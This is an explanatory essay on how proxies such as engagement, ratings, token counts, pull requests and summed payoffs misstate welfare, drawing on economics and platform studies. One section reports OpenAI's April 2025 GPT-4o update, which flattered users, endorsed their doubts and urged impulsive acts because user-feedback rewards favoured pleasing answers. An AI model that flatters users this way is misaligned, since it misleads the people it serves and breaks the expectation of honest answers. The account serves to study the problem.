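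Suppose the price is 10 minus the number of units sold, so customers buy more as the price falls. Each unit costs 2 to make, and setting up a firm costs 1. The firms sell identical goods, and each chooses its output to maximise its own profit, given what the others produce.

| Firms | Units sold | Price | Profit per firm | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 15 | 23 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 27 |
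| 4 | 6.4 | 3.6 | 1.56 | 26.72 |
| 7 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 24.5 |

Total surplus is highest with three firms. A fourth can still make a profit of 1.56, so it enters. It sells 1.6 units, but the other three cut their output by 0.4 each, so customers get only 0.4 units more. They value these at an average of 3.8, and the units cost 2 each to make, for a gain of 0.4 × 1.8 = 0.72. Setting up the firm costs 1, so total surplus falls by 0.28. Firms keep entering until the seventh only breaks even. By then customers are buying more than they did with three firms, at a lower price, but total surplus is 2.5 lower because four more firms have paid to set up.

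Losing customers to a rival is a loss to society here because the price is above the cost of making another unit, so each sale the older firms lose would have produced some surplus. The entrant counts these sales as its own gain and ignores what the older firms lose. If competition pushed the price down to the cost of the last unit, the lost sales would have no surplus, and Mankiw and Whinston prove that the right number of firms would then enter, apart from rounding to whole firms.

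The number of extra firms is a poor measure of the harm. In other versions of this market, thirteen firms enter where five would be best, or twenty-six where eight would. But the loss, as a share of the surplus available if setting up were free, falls from 7.8 per cent with seven firms to 5.2 per cent with thirteen and 3.8 per cent with twenty-six. More extra firms enter because setting up is cheaper, so each one also wastes less. A cartel that keeps the price high does much more harm. New firms then add nothing to output and enter only to share the profits, until set-up costs have used up the cartel's entire gain. In the same kind of market, that can destroy half of the available surplus.

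The result can reverse when firms sell different things. A new restaurant may take diners from its neighbours, but it also gives people a kind of food they couldn't get before, and some of them would have paid more than the menu price. The owner doesn't receive that part of the benefit, so too few restaurants may open. Whether a market has too many firms or too few depends on which effect is larger, and theory alone can't determine that.

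*Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting* examined radio stations in 135 American metropolitan areas. A new station takes much of its audience from existing ones, and every station has costs that don't depend on how many people listen. The study found that free entry caused a large loss when only stations and advertisers were counted. That sum left out the benefit to listeners because they paid nothing. If each extra hour of listening had a modest value to them, the number of stations would have been right.

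## Use and output counted as benefit

An evaluator who counts hours of use as benefit assumes that people stop when they have had enough. For example, the evaluator might credit a radio station with a modest value for every hour of listening, because a bored listener can switch off. But people sometimes go on listening, scrolling or eating well after they have stopped enjoying it, and they could have spent each hour of listening on something else.

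### When a longer visit means a worse service

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, work out what happens if people don't always stop when they want to. They compare an online platform to the host of a party. A guest who empties a bowl of potato chips may love chips, or she may be hoping that the host will move the bowl out of reach. The host can't tell which from the empty bowl. If she empties a bowl of salad, the host can probably refill it without worrying.

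In their model, a user looks through a stream of items, such as posts or videos, and has two sets of preferences. Her considered preferences weigh the items against what else she could do with her time. Her impulses respond only to the item in front of her. If an item triggers an impulse, she goes straight on to the next one without asking herself whether she wants to. Otherwise, she makes a considered choice to stay or leave. Four numbers describe her situation:

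- v is the average value of an item to her, by her considered preferences, while she is still interested.
- W is what the same time would be worth to her elsewhere.
- q is the chance, after each item, that she is still interested.
- p is the chance that an item triggers the impulse to see one more. Kleinberg and colleagues call this *moreishness*.

A visit has two phases. The first lasts until she loses interest, after 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each of these items leaves her better off by v − W. In the second phase she has had enough, but impulse keeps her there for another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs her W. Adding the phases together gives

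length of visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value of visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

She knows herself well enough to stay away if the value would be negative. With v = 3 and W = 1, the model gives these results:

| Content | Items she wants | Items seen on impulse | Length of visit | Value of visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (q = 0.8, p = 0) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| More interesting (q = 0.89) | 9 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
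| More moreish (p = 0.8) | 5 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| More moreish still (p = 0.9) | 5 | 9 | 14 | 1 |
| Even more moreish (p = 0.92) | – | – | She stays away | 0 |

The second and third versions both produce visits of nine items, but one is worth 18 to the user and the other 6. A company that measures only the length of visits can't tell which version it has. If it keeps making the content more moreish because visits are getting longer, they will continue to lengthen until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when moreishness is the only thing that changes, the longest visits are worth exactly nothing to the user. This happens even though the company in the model wants its users to be happy and takes long visits as a sign that they are.

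Moreish content isn't always bad for the user, since an exciting video may be both harder to leave and more enjoyable. If the value of an item rises with its moreishness, so that v = 3 + 0.8p, the value of a visit rises from 10 at p = 0 to 11 at p = 0.5, then falls to zero at about p = 0.93, when visits last nearly 19 items. This user would lose a little if the service removed everything gripping, and would lose all the benefit she gets from it if it maximised the length of her visits.

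Visits can also get longer and worse without any impulse. If each item is worth only 1.5 but she stays interested for ten of them, the visit is twice as long as the original and worth half as much.

In the model, a person's considered preferences count as her real ones, which is a moral judgement as much as a psychological one. Someone might reasonably object that an evening of unplanned fun is worth having, but even then, the length of a visit doesn't show whether she had fun. The company needs other evidence, and the obvious way to get it is to ask her.

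### What Twitter users said they wanted

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked users of Twitter, now X, this question. Twitter ranked tweets by predicting how a user would engage with them, such as by replying or lingering for at least two minutes. Its own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the platform with this ranking than with a list of the latest tweets.

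Over two weeks in February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users. Each installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown them and hid the page so they couldn't read them yet. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and said for each tweet whether they wanted to see others like it.

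Users rated the tweets from Twitter's ranking slightly higher overall than those from the plain list, but only by 0.06 standard deviations, which is a very small difference. (A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of a rating from the average.) They rated the ranking's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the plain list's. The ranking's political tweets also expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations, and readers felt angrier after reading them. The ranking increased the time people spent, but it gave them more of the political tweets they said they didn't want. Over all tweets, it served them about as well as the plain list, so the extra time was not evidence of a much better service.

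What people say they want is also an imperfect measure. When Milli and colleagues reordered the same tweets by users' answers, the top ten became less angry and less partisan, but mostly because tweets from the other political side dropped out. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A user might be happier with such a list, but the people it insults, and anyone who wants voters to hear both sides, have reason to object.

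The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they judged about twenty tweets at a single point in time. The results therefore apply to one ranking in early 2023. The design will stay useful longer than the results, because it has the same person judge both what a system chose and a plain alternative.

### Flattery in ChatGPT

A rating is a more direct sign of approval than time spent, but people usually give it before they know what the answer led to. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this problem in an update to GPT-4o, the model that ChatGPT then used. The company rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and found it made the model noticeably more eager to please. Besides flattering people, the model endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

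OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score each answer. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI thought this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Suppose that the main signal scores a frank answer at 1 and a flattering one at 0.6, while users' feedback scores them at 0.3 and 0.9. If feedback makes up 20 per cent of the reward, the frank answer scores 0.86 in total and the flattering one 0.66. If it makes up 50 per cent, the totals are 0.65 and 0.75. Training favours flattery once feedback makes up more than 40 per cent of the reward, even if every user gives honest feedback.

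The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a small trial with real users. OpenAI judged the trial by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between answers and how they used the product. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because users in the trial seemed to like it. OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process, and the trial was a weak check for it. Training had already pushed the model towards answers that earn a thumbs-up, so a high rating partly confirmed that the training had worked. OpenAI started to withdraw the update on 28 April.

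In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. For example, a man who asks about leaving his job to start a doubtful business may give a thumbs-up to a reply that praises his courage. That thumbs-up will still be the only feedback on record if he regrets the decision a year later.

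This is OpenAI's own account, and the update combined several changes, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery came from the feedback signal. OpenAI also says the signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. It promised to add tests for flattery and to let doubts about a model's behaviour block a release even when the trial results look good, but it didn't promise to stop using such signals.

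### Tokens on a leaderboard

By early 2026, several large technology companies were ranking their staff by how many *tokens* they used. A token is the unit of text that an AI model reads or writes, about three quarters of a word, and AI companies usually charge by the token. Tokens are therefore a cost to the employer, like fuel for a lorry, but ranking staff by token use counts that cost as a benefit.

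Munis (2026), in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*, reports that an employee at Meta built the best-known board. It covered more than 85,000 staff, listed the top 250 and gave them titles such as "Token Legend". The staff used about 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, which would cost about $300 million at $5 per million tokens, the price Munis uses for one of the models. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, puts the bill at $900 million at public prices but thinks Meta's discount could have reduced it to something over $100 million.

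The top user also reportedly used 281 billion tokens, but it is unclear whether that was per day, per week or per month. The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard* says only that this person "averaged" 281 billion. Munis uses the same word but estimates that the user could have cost Meta more than $1.4 million. At $5 per million tokens, 281 billion tokens cost $1.405 million, which suggests that the figure is a total for the 30 days. If it were a daily average, one person would have used 8.4 trillion tokens in the month, or 14 per cent of the whole company's total. A weekly average that high is conceivable, since OpenAI's top user used 210 billion tokens in one week in March. The 30-day total is by far the most likely reading, but the word "averaged" leaves some doubt.

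The board came down two days after the press reported on it. Its closing notice attributed this to people sharing its data outside the company. Meta said in a statement that the employee had decided to take it down without being asked to by the company. Gergely suggests that Meta may have noticed how much waste the board was causing, but neither the notice nor the statement mentions waste. Meta also had an official dashboard of token use for its software engineers.

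Amazon set a target for more than 80 per cent of its developers to use AI every week, and began tracking token use on internal leaderboards. The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*, which relays a report in the Financial Times, says some staff gave unnecessary jobs to MeshClaw, an in-house tool for creating AI agents, to raise their token counts. Officially, these counts played no part in performance reviews, but one employee said managers were looking at them anyway. That belief was probably enough to change how people worked.

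To use more tokens, some staff at Meta left agents running for hours. An engineer at Microsoft, which had a similar board, told Gergely that he asked AI models questions that the documentation already answered, although this was ten times slower. He also had them build prototypes of features he never meant to work on, then threw the results away. He was new and worried about his job, and he did this to avoid looking like someone who used too little AI, not to win.

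Salesforce showed its engineers the minimum they were expected to spend on tools and let them look up what their colleagues were spending. Many of them aimed for slightly more than the average. If everyone does this, the average keeps rising. If each member of a group starts at $170 a month and then spends 5 per cent more than the previous month's average, each will be spending about $305 a month after a year, even if they have no more work for the tools to do.

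None of these people faked an entry, and neither did the British banks in their round-tripping. Gergely's evidence is interviews with unnamed engineers, which show how people inflated their use but not what share of the 60 trillion tokens was waste.

Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, supported high token use, saying that his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive. Even if that estimate is right, it concerns one exceptional person, who may use many tokens because he has many good ideas. If so, rewarding token use would resemble the city's mistake with its library loans, because it would increase token use without giving people more good ideas.

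By late July 2026, companies were starting to economise on AI, according to ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI 'tokenmaxxing' fades* (2026). A consultant at Bain said that a firm with 20,000 developers, each using $200 worth of tokens a month, would spend $4 million a month, and that such bills had been doubling almost every other month. Some companies now send easy requests to cheaper models, and The Information has reported that Meta also plans to limit its internal AI spending. An employer who then rewarded staff for low token use would make the opposite mistake, because some token use is for useful work.

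### When it makes sense to count use

A count of use is most informative when a tool is new. Suppose a company buys an AI tool for 1,000 people and finds after a month that 600 of them have never opened it. Those 600 can't have benefited from using it, and the company can ask them why they haven't tried it. Finding out whether the other 400 are doing better work may take a year, whereas the usage log is available immediately and costs almost nothing. A low count is also easier to interpret than a high one, because an unused tool benefits nobody, while heavy use may reflect anything from a breakthrough to an agent left running by mistake.

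Shopify, which makes software for online shops, built a token leaderboard in 2025, before the practice spread. Gergely thinks it worked well because the tools were still weak and many developers needed a push to try them. The head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, talked to the heaviest users to find out what they were building. If someone's spending suddenly jumped, an automatic cut-off stopped them until they confirmed that they had intended it, which exposed runaway agents and faults in Shopify's own systems. The company later renamed the board a "usage dashboard" to discourage people from competing. Thawar says he learnt more from looking at whose tokens were the most expensive than at who had used the most. These are the company's own judgements, but using the figures to decide whom to ask about their work is sensible.

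Use may sometimes be the goal. One engineer at Meta suspected that the company wanted the leaderboard to generate records of people working with AI, which it could use to train its next model. That is a guess, and it fits poorly with Meta's account that an employee built the leaderboard independently. If it were true, the count would have measured roughly what the company wanted.

### Twice as many pull requests

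Other employers count what people produce with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies one software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer announced that engineers should use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, and chose merged pull requests per engineer as the measure. A *pull request* is a proposed change to a program. Other people normally review it, and if they approve, someone merges it into the main version.

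He and colleagues had data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Part of this rise was common to the whole company, so they compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among coworkers in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026.

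Developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Two stricter methods give average effects of only about 14 and 18 per cent for starting to use AI, and the 18 per cent estimate could be due to chance. He and colleagues reply that these methods understate an effect that grows with experience. On their main estimates, output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer first used AI and kept rising as they used it more. This employer could therefore have learned something about output from token counts, although productive developers also use more tokens because they produce more.

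People don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces, even though a target like this rewards doing so. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. New features and bug fixes increased faster than pull requests as a whole, and extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain. This is good evidence against the simplest kinds of gaming, but the size of a change is a weaker sign of its substance than it used to be, because AI makes extra lines easy to write.

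Quality did not collapse either. The share of pull requests that people merged fell from 91 to 85 per cent, and the share that undid earlier changes stayed flat. But how much a merge rate shows about quality depends on the review behind it, and reviewing had changed a great deal. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. Automated reviews filled the gap as the share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent.

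| For every 100 pull requests before | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39 | 65 |
| Approved by a human without comment | 50 | 146 |
| With no human review | 11 | 99 |

These figures are approximate because they combine the growth in volume with the changes in the shares. People commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that went through without any human looking at them rose about ninefold. The company had set a target for merged pull requests but none for careful reviews, which is the situation that causes problems in the multitask model. The automated reviews may be good enough. If they aren't, fewer people would be able to notice, and faults that nobody has found would not show up in the rate of reversals, which stayed flat.

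One company's experience may not be typical. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at public projects from 224 organisations that develop AI. Humans reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, both before and after AI agents became common. The review rate for those with traces of AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the paper weighted results by contributor, which suggests that a fairly small number of prolific users account for it.

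Spending also rose. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code, the main AI tool at the company He and colleagues studied, went from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer grew by a factor of about 1.7. Spending per pull request therefore rose from roughly $1.60 to $19. The early figure leaves out Cursor, which many developers were still using, so part of the increase is probably due to developers switching from Cursor to Claude Code. A useful change to a program is still cheap at $19, but a useless one costs the same and also counts as 1 toward the target. He and colleagues say that their checks do not show the value of the added code.

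### From code to software that people use

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) track developers' work further towards its users. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each developer who adopted AI tools with a similarly active one from a year earlier. They then estimated how much AI had raised each kind of output for developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from tools that complete a line of code to agents that work alone.

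| What they counted | Output, as a multiple of output without AI | What the count leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 | Whether the program needed them |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 | Whether anyone else accepted the changes |
| Pull requests | 2.5 | Whether the changes made a better product |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 | Whether the projects were ever finished |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 | Whether anyone used them |

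An employer could truthfully report that AI had multiplied output by 17 or raised it by 30 per cent, depending on which row it chose. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) shows a similar gap. Using an earlier classification of Python code, it estimates that AI wrote 29 per cent of Python functions in the United States, but that this raised code contributions by only 3.6 per cent.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by the human work that remains at each stage. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between what AI produces and what people then do with it. This number measures how easily one can replace the other, and zero would mean not at all. In a simplified version with one stage, in which code C and human work H matter equally, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

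output = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If C and H both start at 1, so does output. Doubling the code raises output by 21 per cent, and multiplying it by 17 raises output by 26 per cent. More code cannot raise output further unless people also do more reviewing, testing and deciding. The limit would rise if AI took over some of that work too, so these estimates apply only to the tools and working habits of 2022 to 2026.

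The researchers also looked at four places where people get software, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's store and hardly at all in one of the others. The researchers used ratings and downloads to estimate the total use of new apps in their first three months, and it did not rise in any of the four. A growing share of new apps had almost no users. These apps may be poor, or people may not have discovered them yet, and Demirer and colleagues say their data can't distinguish between the two.

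The tools may still have done some good. App stores leave out the software that companies write for themselves, which may have improved. A version with ten new features counts as one release, the same as a version with one. If a developer finishes the same app in half the time, the surplus goes up but the number of apps doesn't. Downloads and ratings still measure only use, and an app that helps someone fill in a tax return in five minutes may do her more good than a game she opens every day and wishes she could delete.

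## Averages, minimums and other ways to combine payoffs

An evaluator who knew exactly what an app was worth to each user would still have to decide how to compare one person's gain with another's loss. Economists usually compare them in money, by asking what each person would pay.

Suppose an airport can send its flights over one household with an income of 200,000 a year or over nine households with 20,000 each. The noise would bother every household equally, and each would give up 1 per cent of its income to avoid it. The rich household would pay 2,000, and the other nine together would pay 9 × 200 = 1,800. Judged by these totals, the airport should disturb the nine, for a recorded gain of 200. The calculation counts every household exactly once, but it gives the rich household's quiet ten times the weight of any other household's because its income is ten times as high.

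If the nine households each earned 25,000, they would offer 2,250 and the flights would go the other way, although the noise would be the same. *Consumer Surplus, the Coase Theorem, and the Lack of a Unique Objectively* (Lozada, 2020) argues more generally that the set of efficient outcomes usually changes when the distribution of income does.

### Could the winners pay the losers?

Economists turned to money because they had given up on measuring satisfaction. *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, an entry in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, explains that nineteenth-century utilitarians thought of happiness as something like weight, which one could in theory measure in each person and add up. Nobody found a way to do it. Economists could still observe what a person chooses, but a choice shows only what she prefers, not how strongly or how her gain compares with anyone else's.

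In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a test that seemed to avoid such comparisons, and Harberger's unweighted sums later relied on it. A change passes if the winners could compensate the losers in full and still be better off. Kaldor's example was Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846, which helped people who bought bread and hurt landowners. Kaldor considered whether to actually compensate the landowners a political question.

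The airport's decision passes because the rich household could pay each of the nine other households 210, more than the 200 each would need, and still be 110 better off. If it does pay, everyone gains and there is little to object to, but if it doesn't, the nine households get the noise and no compensation.

Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that the test can approve both a change and its reversal. *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Just, Schmitz and Zerbe, 2012) discusses an example by the legal philosopher Coleman. A man has two units of wheat and a woman has one unit of cotton. A project would leave him with one unit of wheat and her with two of cotton. Both would rather have one unit of each good than two of either.

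After the project, she could give him a unit of cotton. He would then have one unit of each good, which he prefers to his original two of wheat, and she would have one unit of cotton, as she did before the project, so the project passes. But if they then undid it, he would have two units of wheat and could give her one. She would then have one unit of each, which she prefers to two of cotton, and he would have one unit of wheat, as he did under the project, so undoing it passes too.

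Scitovsky's remedy was to approve a change only if it passes the compensation test and its reversal does not. Paul Samuelson thought this too weak, because the verdict can depend on how people divide the new goods. He wanted a change to pass only if, for every way of dividing the old goods, there is some way of dividing the new ones that everyone prefers, a standard few real policies could meet.

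Just and colleagues reply that reversals hardly matter in practice. In their version of Coleman's example, an acre grows one unit of either crop, so the man could plant cotton on one of his two acres and have one unit of each without any project. Once both people have made the best of their land, neither the project nor its reversal passes, because the winner would have to give up the whole gain to compensate the loser. They also prove that, with fixed technology, a reversal can happen only if somebody wants less of one of the goods as they get richer. New technology can cause a reversal only if it lets people produce more of some combinations of goods and less of others. No reversal happens if the winners actually compensate the losers.

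### A gain out of nothing

In practice, evaluators estimate what each winner would pay for the change and what each loser would need in compensation, then add up these amounts, called *compensating variations*, counting the losers' as negative. They rarely look for a set of payments that would satisfy everyone. *The Welfare Foundations of Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Boadway, 1974) shows that the sum can be positive even when the winners could not compensate the losers.

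A village of two people has 21 loaves and 6 bottles of wine. Ada consumes bread and wine only together, one loaf per bottle. Ben ranks his options by multiplying his loaves by his bottles, so 20 loaves and 5 bottles are as good to him as 25 loaves and 4 bottles. A new rule moves four loaves and four bottles from Ben to Ada.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ben | 20 loaves, 5 bottles | 16 loaves, 1 bottle |
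| Ada | 1 loaf, 1 bottle | 5 loaves, 5 bottles |
| Price of a bottle | 4 loaves | 16 loaves |

Wine costs more after the change because Ben has so little of it left. At the new price, Ada's gain is worth 4 + (4 × 16) = 68 loaves, and Ben's goods are worth 16 + 16 = 32. The cheapest bundle that would leave him as well off as before is 40 loaves and 2.5 bottles, since 40 × 2.5 = 20 × 5. That bundle costs 80 loaves, so he needs 80 − 32 = 48 in compensation. The evaluator records a net gain of 68 − 48 = 20 loaves.

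But the village doesn't have 40 loaves. With the bread and wine that exist, Ada can make Ben as well off as before only by giving back everything she received. The evaluator assumed that Ben could buy as much as he liked at the going price, which is reasonable for one shopper but false for a whole village. If the village reversed the rule, the price would return to 4. Ben would gain 24, Ada would lose 20, and the evaluator would record another gain, of 4. The recorded total can rise without limit as the same food moves back and forth.

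Just and colleagues' proof doesn't remove this problem, because they measure each person's gain in units of one good, while Boadway's result concerns gains measured at changing market prices. *The Case against the Use of the Sum of Compensating Variations* (Blackorby and Donaldson, 1990) concludes that evaluators should not use the sum as a test at all. It argues that such contradictions can be ruled out only if all households have almost identical tastes.

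That seems too harsh for small projects. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law notes that the sums are consistent when relative prices stay the same, as cost-benefit studies normally assume. A new footbridge will hardly change the price of wine, but a national tax reform might. *The Boadway Paradox Revisited* (Johansson and Kriström, 2022) also offers a way to calculate compensating variations so that a pure redistribution adds up to zero, as it should.

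### Weighting the gains

An evaluator can correct for income by multiplying each person's gain by a *distributional weight*, which is larger for poorer people. The weight is often inversely proportional to income. If the airport's poorer neighbours have a weight of 1, the rich household has a weight of 0.1. Its 2,000 then counts as 200, against 1,800 for the other nine, so the flights go over the rich household.

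Weights can also end the contradiction in the village. If Ada's gains and losses count double, the new rule scores 136 − 48 = +88, and reversing it scores 24 − 40 = −16. The contradiction remains if Ada's weight is between about 0.7 and 1.2 times Ben's. Weights outside that range give a consistent answer, but choosing them means deciding whose welfare matters more, which is the judgement Kaldor and Hicks hoped to avoid. An evaluator who leaves the weights out still makes that judgement, by assuming that a dollar matters equally to everyone.

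A more practical objection is that weights can let wasteful projects pass. With the airport's weights, a project that costs the rich household 900 and brings a poor one 100 passes, since 100 is more than 0.1 × 900. If the government could instead tax the rich household 900 and give the poor one even 500 of it in cash, the poor household would be far better off. This is a good reason to choose projects by their unweighted totals and help the poor through taxes and benefits, but only if the government actually makes those transfers to people like the nine households under the flight path.

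### Adding people

Weights change how much each person counts, but a sum still grows when more people are added. In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that if a larger sum of welfare is always better, then for any population of ten billion people with excellent lives, there must be a much larger population that would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. He called this the *Repugnant Conclusion*. If an excellent life is worth 100 and a barely good one is worth 1, ten billion excellent lives add up to 1,000 billion, and 2,000 billion barely good ones add up to twice as much.

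The arithmetic is the same as in the volume effect, but this case involves no proxy and no gaming. Each of the 2,000 billion lives really is worth 1 to the person who lives it. Someone who objects is rejecting the target itself, or at least the *total view*, which holds that the best outcome is the one with the most welfare. The total view does not support inflated counts. Its supporters would want fewer interactions with a 45 per cent chance of success, because each one lowered the true total by 0.75.

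The case for accepting the conclusion is better than its name suggests. One defence, which the philosopher Michael Huemer has developed, compares three populations:

| Population | People and welfare | Total, in billions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion at 100 | 1,000 |
| B | 10 billion at 101, and 990 billion at 1 | 2,000 |
| C | 1,000 billion at 3 | 3,000 |

B seems better than A, because the original ten billion are better off and the others have lives worth living. C seems better than B, because it has the same number of people, more welfare and no inequality. If C is better than B and B is better than A, then C is better than A. Anyone who disagrees must reject one of these steps, for example by holding that it is bad to create people whose lives are worth living, even when this benefits everybody else.

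Judging populations by their average welfare avoids the conclusion but has stranger results. If ten people are at 100, adding one person who suffers, at −50, lowers the average to about 86, while adding ten people with good lives, at 50, lowers it to 75. On the average view, creating the one miserable person is therefore better than creating the ten contented ones. If everyone alive were in agony at −100, doubling the population by adding people at −80 would count as an improvement. Whether a couple today should have a child would also depend partly on how happy the ancient Egyptians were.

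In *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), 29 philosophers, economists and others agreed that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. Some of them think the conclusion is true, some are unsure, and others doubt that it makes sense. Their agreement doesn't prove anything about ethics, but it does show that an evaluator can't dismiss a total merely because it favours many small benefits over a few large ones.

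### The surgeons' report cards

The people who run a clinic or a platform can raise its average payoff by turning people away. The interactions with a 90 per cent chance of success had a recorded average of 1.7. Interactions with a 70 per cent chance would have a recorded average of 1.1 and a true average of 0.5. Adding a hundred of these to the original hundred would raise the true total from 150 to 200 but lower the recorded average to 1.4, so a manager judged by the average would refuse them all.

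Managers can also raise averages by moving people between groups. One clinic's patients have benefits of 5, 6 and 7, and another's have benefits of 1, 2 and 3. If the patient with 5 moves to the second clinic and her benefit stays the same, the averages rise from 6 to 6.5 and from 2 to 2.75.

Heart surgery shows how much harm turning people away can do. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing the death rates of bypass patients for each hospital and surgeon. A surgeon might see 90 ordinary patients, each with a 2 per cent risk of dying in the operation, and 10 severely ill ones, of whom two would die if he operated and four if he didn't. If he operates on everyone, he can expect 3.8 deaths, a rate of 3.8 per cent. If he refuses the ten, his rate falls to 2 per cent, but expected deaths among the 100 patients rise to 5.8.

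Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon can see signs of trouble that are missing from a database. Even with a fair adjustment, one or two unlucky deaths could put a surgeon who had done few operations at the bottom of the ranking. In a survey, 63 per cent of cardiac surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on high-risk patients.

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, measured what happened to the patients by comparing trends in the two states with trends elsewhere. They used records from 1987 to 1994 of elderly Americans on Medicare, the public insurance scheme. Besides bypass patients, they followed everyone admitted with a heart attack. People having a heart attack are usually taken to the nearest hospital, so surgeons had little control over who was in this group, and it included the patients they turned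 down.

Bypass operations went to healthier patients than before. These patients' hospital spending in the year before the operation, one measure of illness, fell by about 4 to 5 per cent relative to other states. Heart attack patients showed no such fall. The share of heart attack patients who had a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from a base of about 13 per cent, with the increase entirely among the healthier ones. The death rate within a year of a bypass fell by about 1 percentage point. Surgeons were therefore doing more operations with better average results, and earlier studies that looked only at bypass patients had concluded that care was improving.

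Heart attack patients as a whole did worse, and their rate of readmission for heart failure rose by about half a percentage point. Among those who had already been in hospital the year before, this rate rose by 2.3 points more than among the others, and the rate of second heart attacks rose by half a point more. The overall rates were 9.4 per cent and 5.5 per cent. The previously hospitalised patients were also less likely to get angioplasty, in which a doctor widens a blocked artery with a balloon. One version of the analysis also found more deaths in this group, but another did not. The healthier patients benefited slightly, and hospital costs went up, though the rise is uncertain.

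Dranove and colleagues conclude that the report cards reduced welfare in the short run. Their data cover at most the first four years, and over a longer period weak surgeons might improve or stop operating. One benefit was that more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals. The researchers suggest reporting results for everyone with an illness instead of everyone who has an operation, because a surgeon who declines to operate on a heart attack patient can't easily remove her from a count of heart attack patients.

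### Looking only at the worst off

To avoid hiding harm to a few people in a total or an average, an evaluator can judge a system by its lowest payoff. The score would then depend on the sick patients whom surgeons refused, but it would leave out everyone else's payoffs. Payoffs of 2, 3 and 3 score higher than payoffs of 1, 100 and 100, and a vaccine that saved a thousand lives wouldn't raise the score if the worst-off person didn't need it.

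The minimum is also much more sensitive to random errors than a large total is. If everyone's true payoff is 4 and the records contain ordinary random errors of about 1, the lowest recorded payoff will typically be about 2.5 among 10 people and about 0.8 among 1,000. The recorded minimum would therefore fall as the system grew, even if nobody's true payoff changed.

People also have reasons to distort the minimum. When payoffs are self-reported, anyone who wants more help can claim to be the worst off. A manager can raise the score by dropping the worst-off person from the record. The minimum works better as a warning alongside another measure, because the evaluator can use a sudden fall to identify whom to visit.

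### Multiplying instead of adding

The mathematician John Nash proposed a different formula in 1950, in a theory of bargaining. Each person has a *fallback*, the payoff they would get if there were no agreement. The evaluator subtracts it from what they get under the agreement and multiplies the gains together. For two people with payoffs u₁ and u₂ and fallbacks d₁ and d₂,

Nash product = (u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

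If two players have 10 to share and would each get zero without a deal, the product of their gains is 25 for an even split and only 9 for a split of 9 and 1. The sum is 10 in both cases. The product favours balance but also takes account of the size of the gains, so gains of 9 and 4 score 36, more than 5 and 5.

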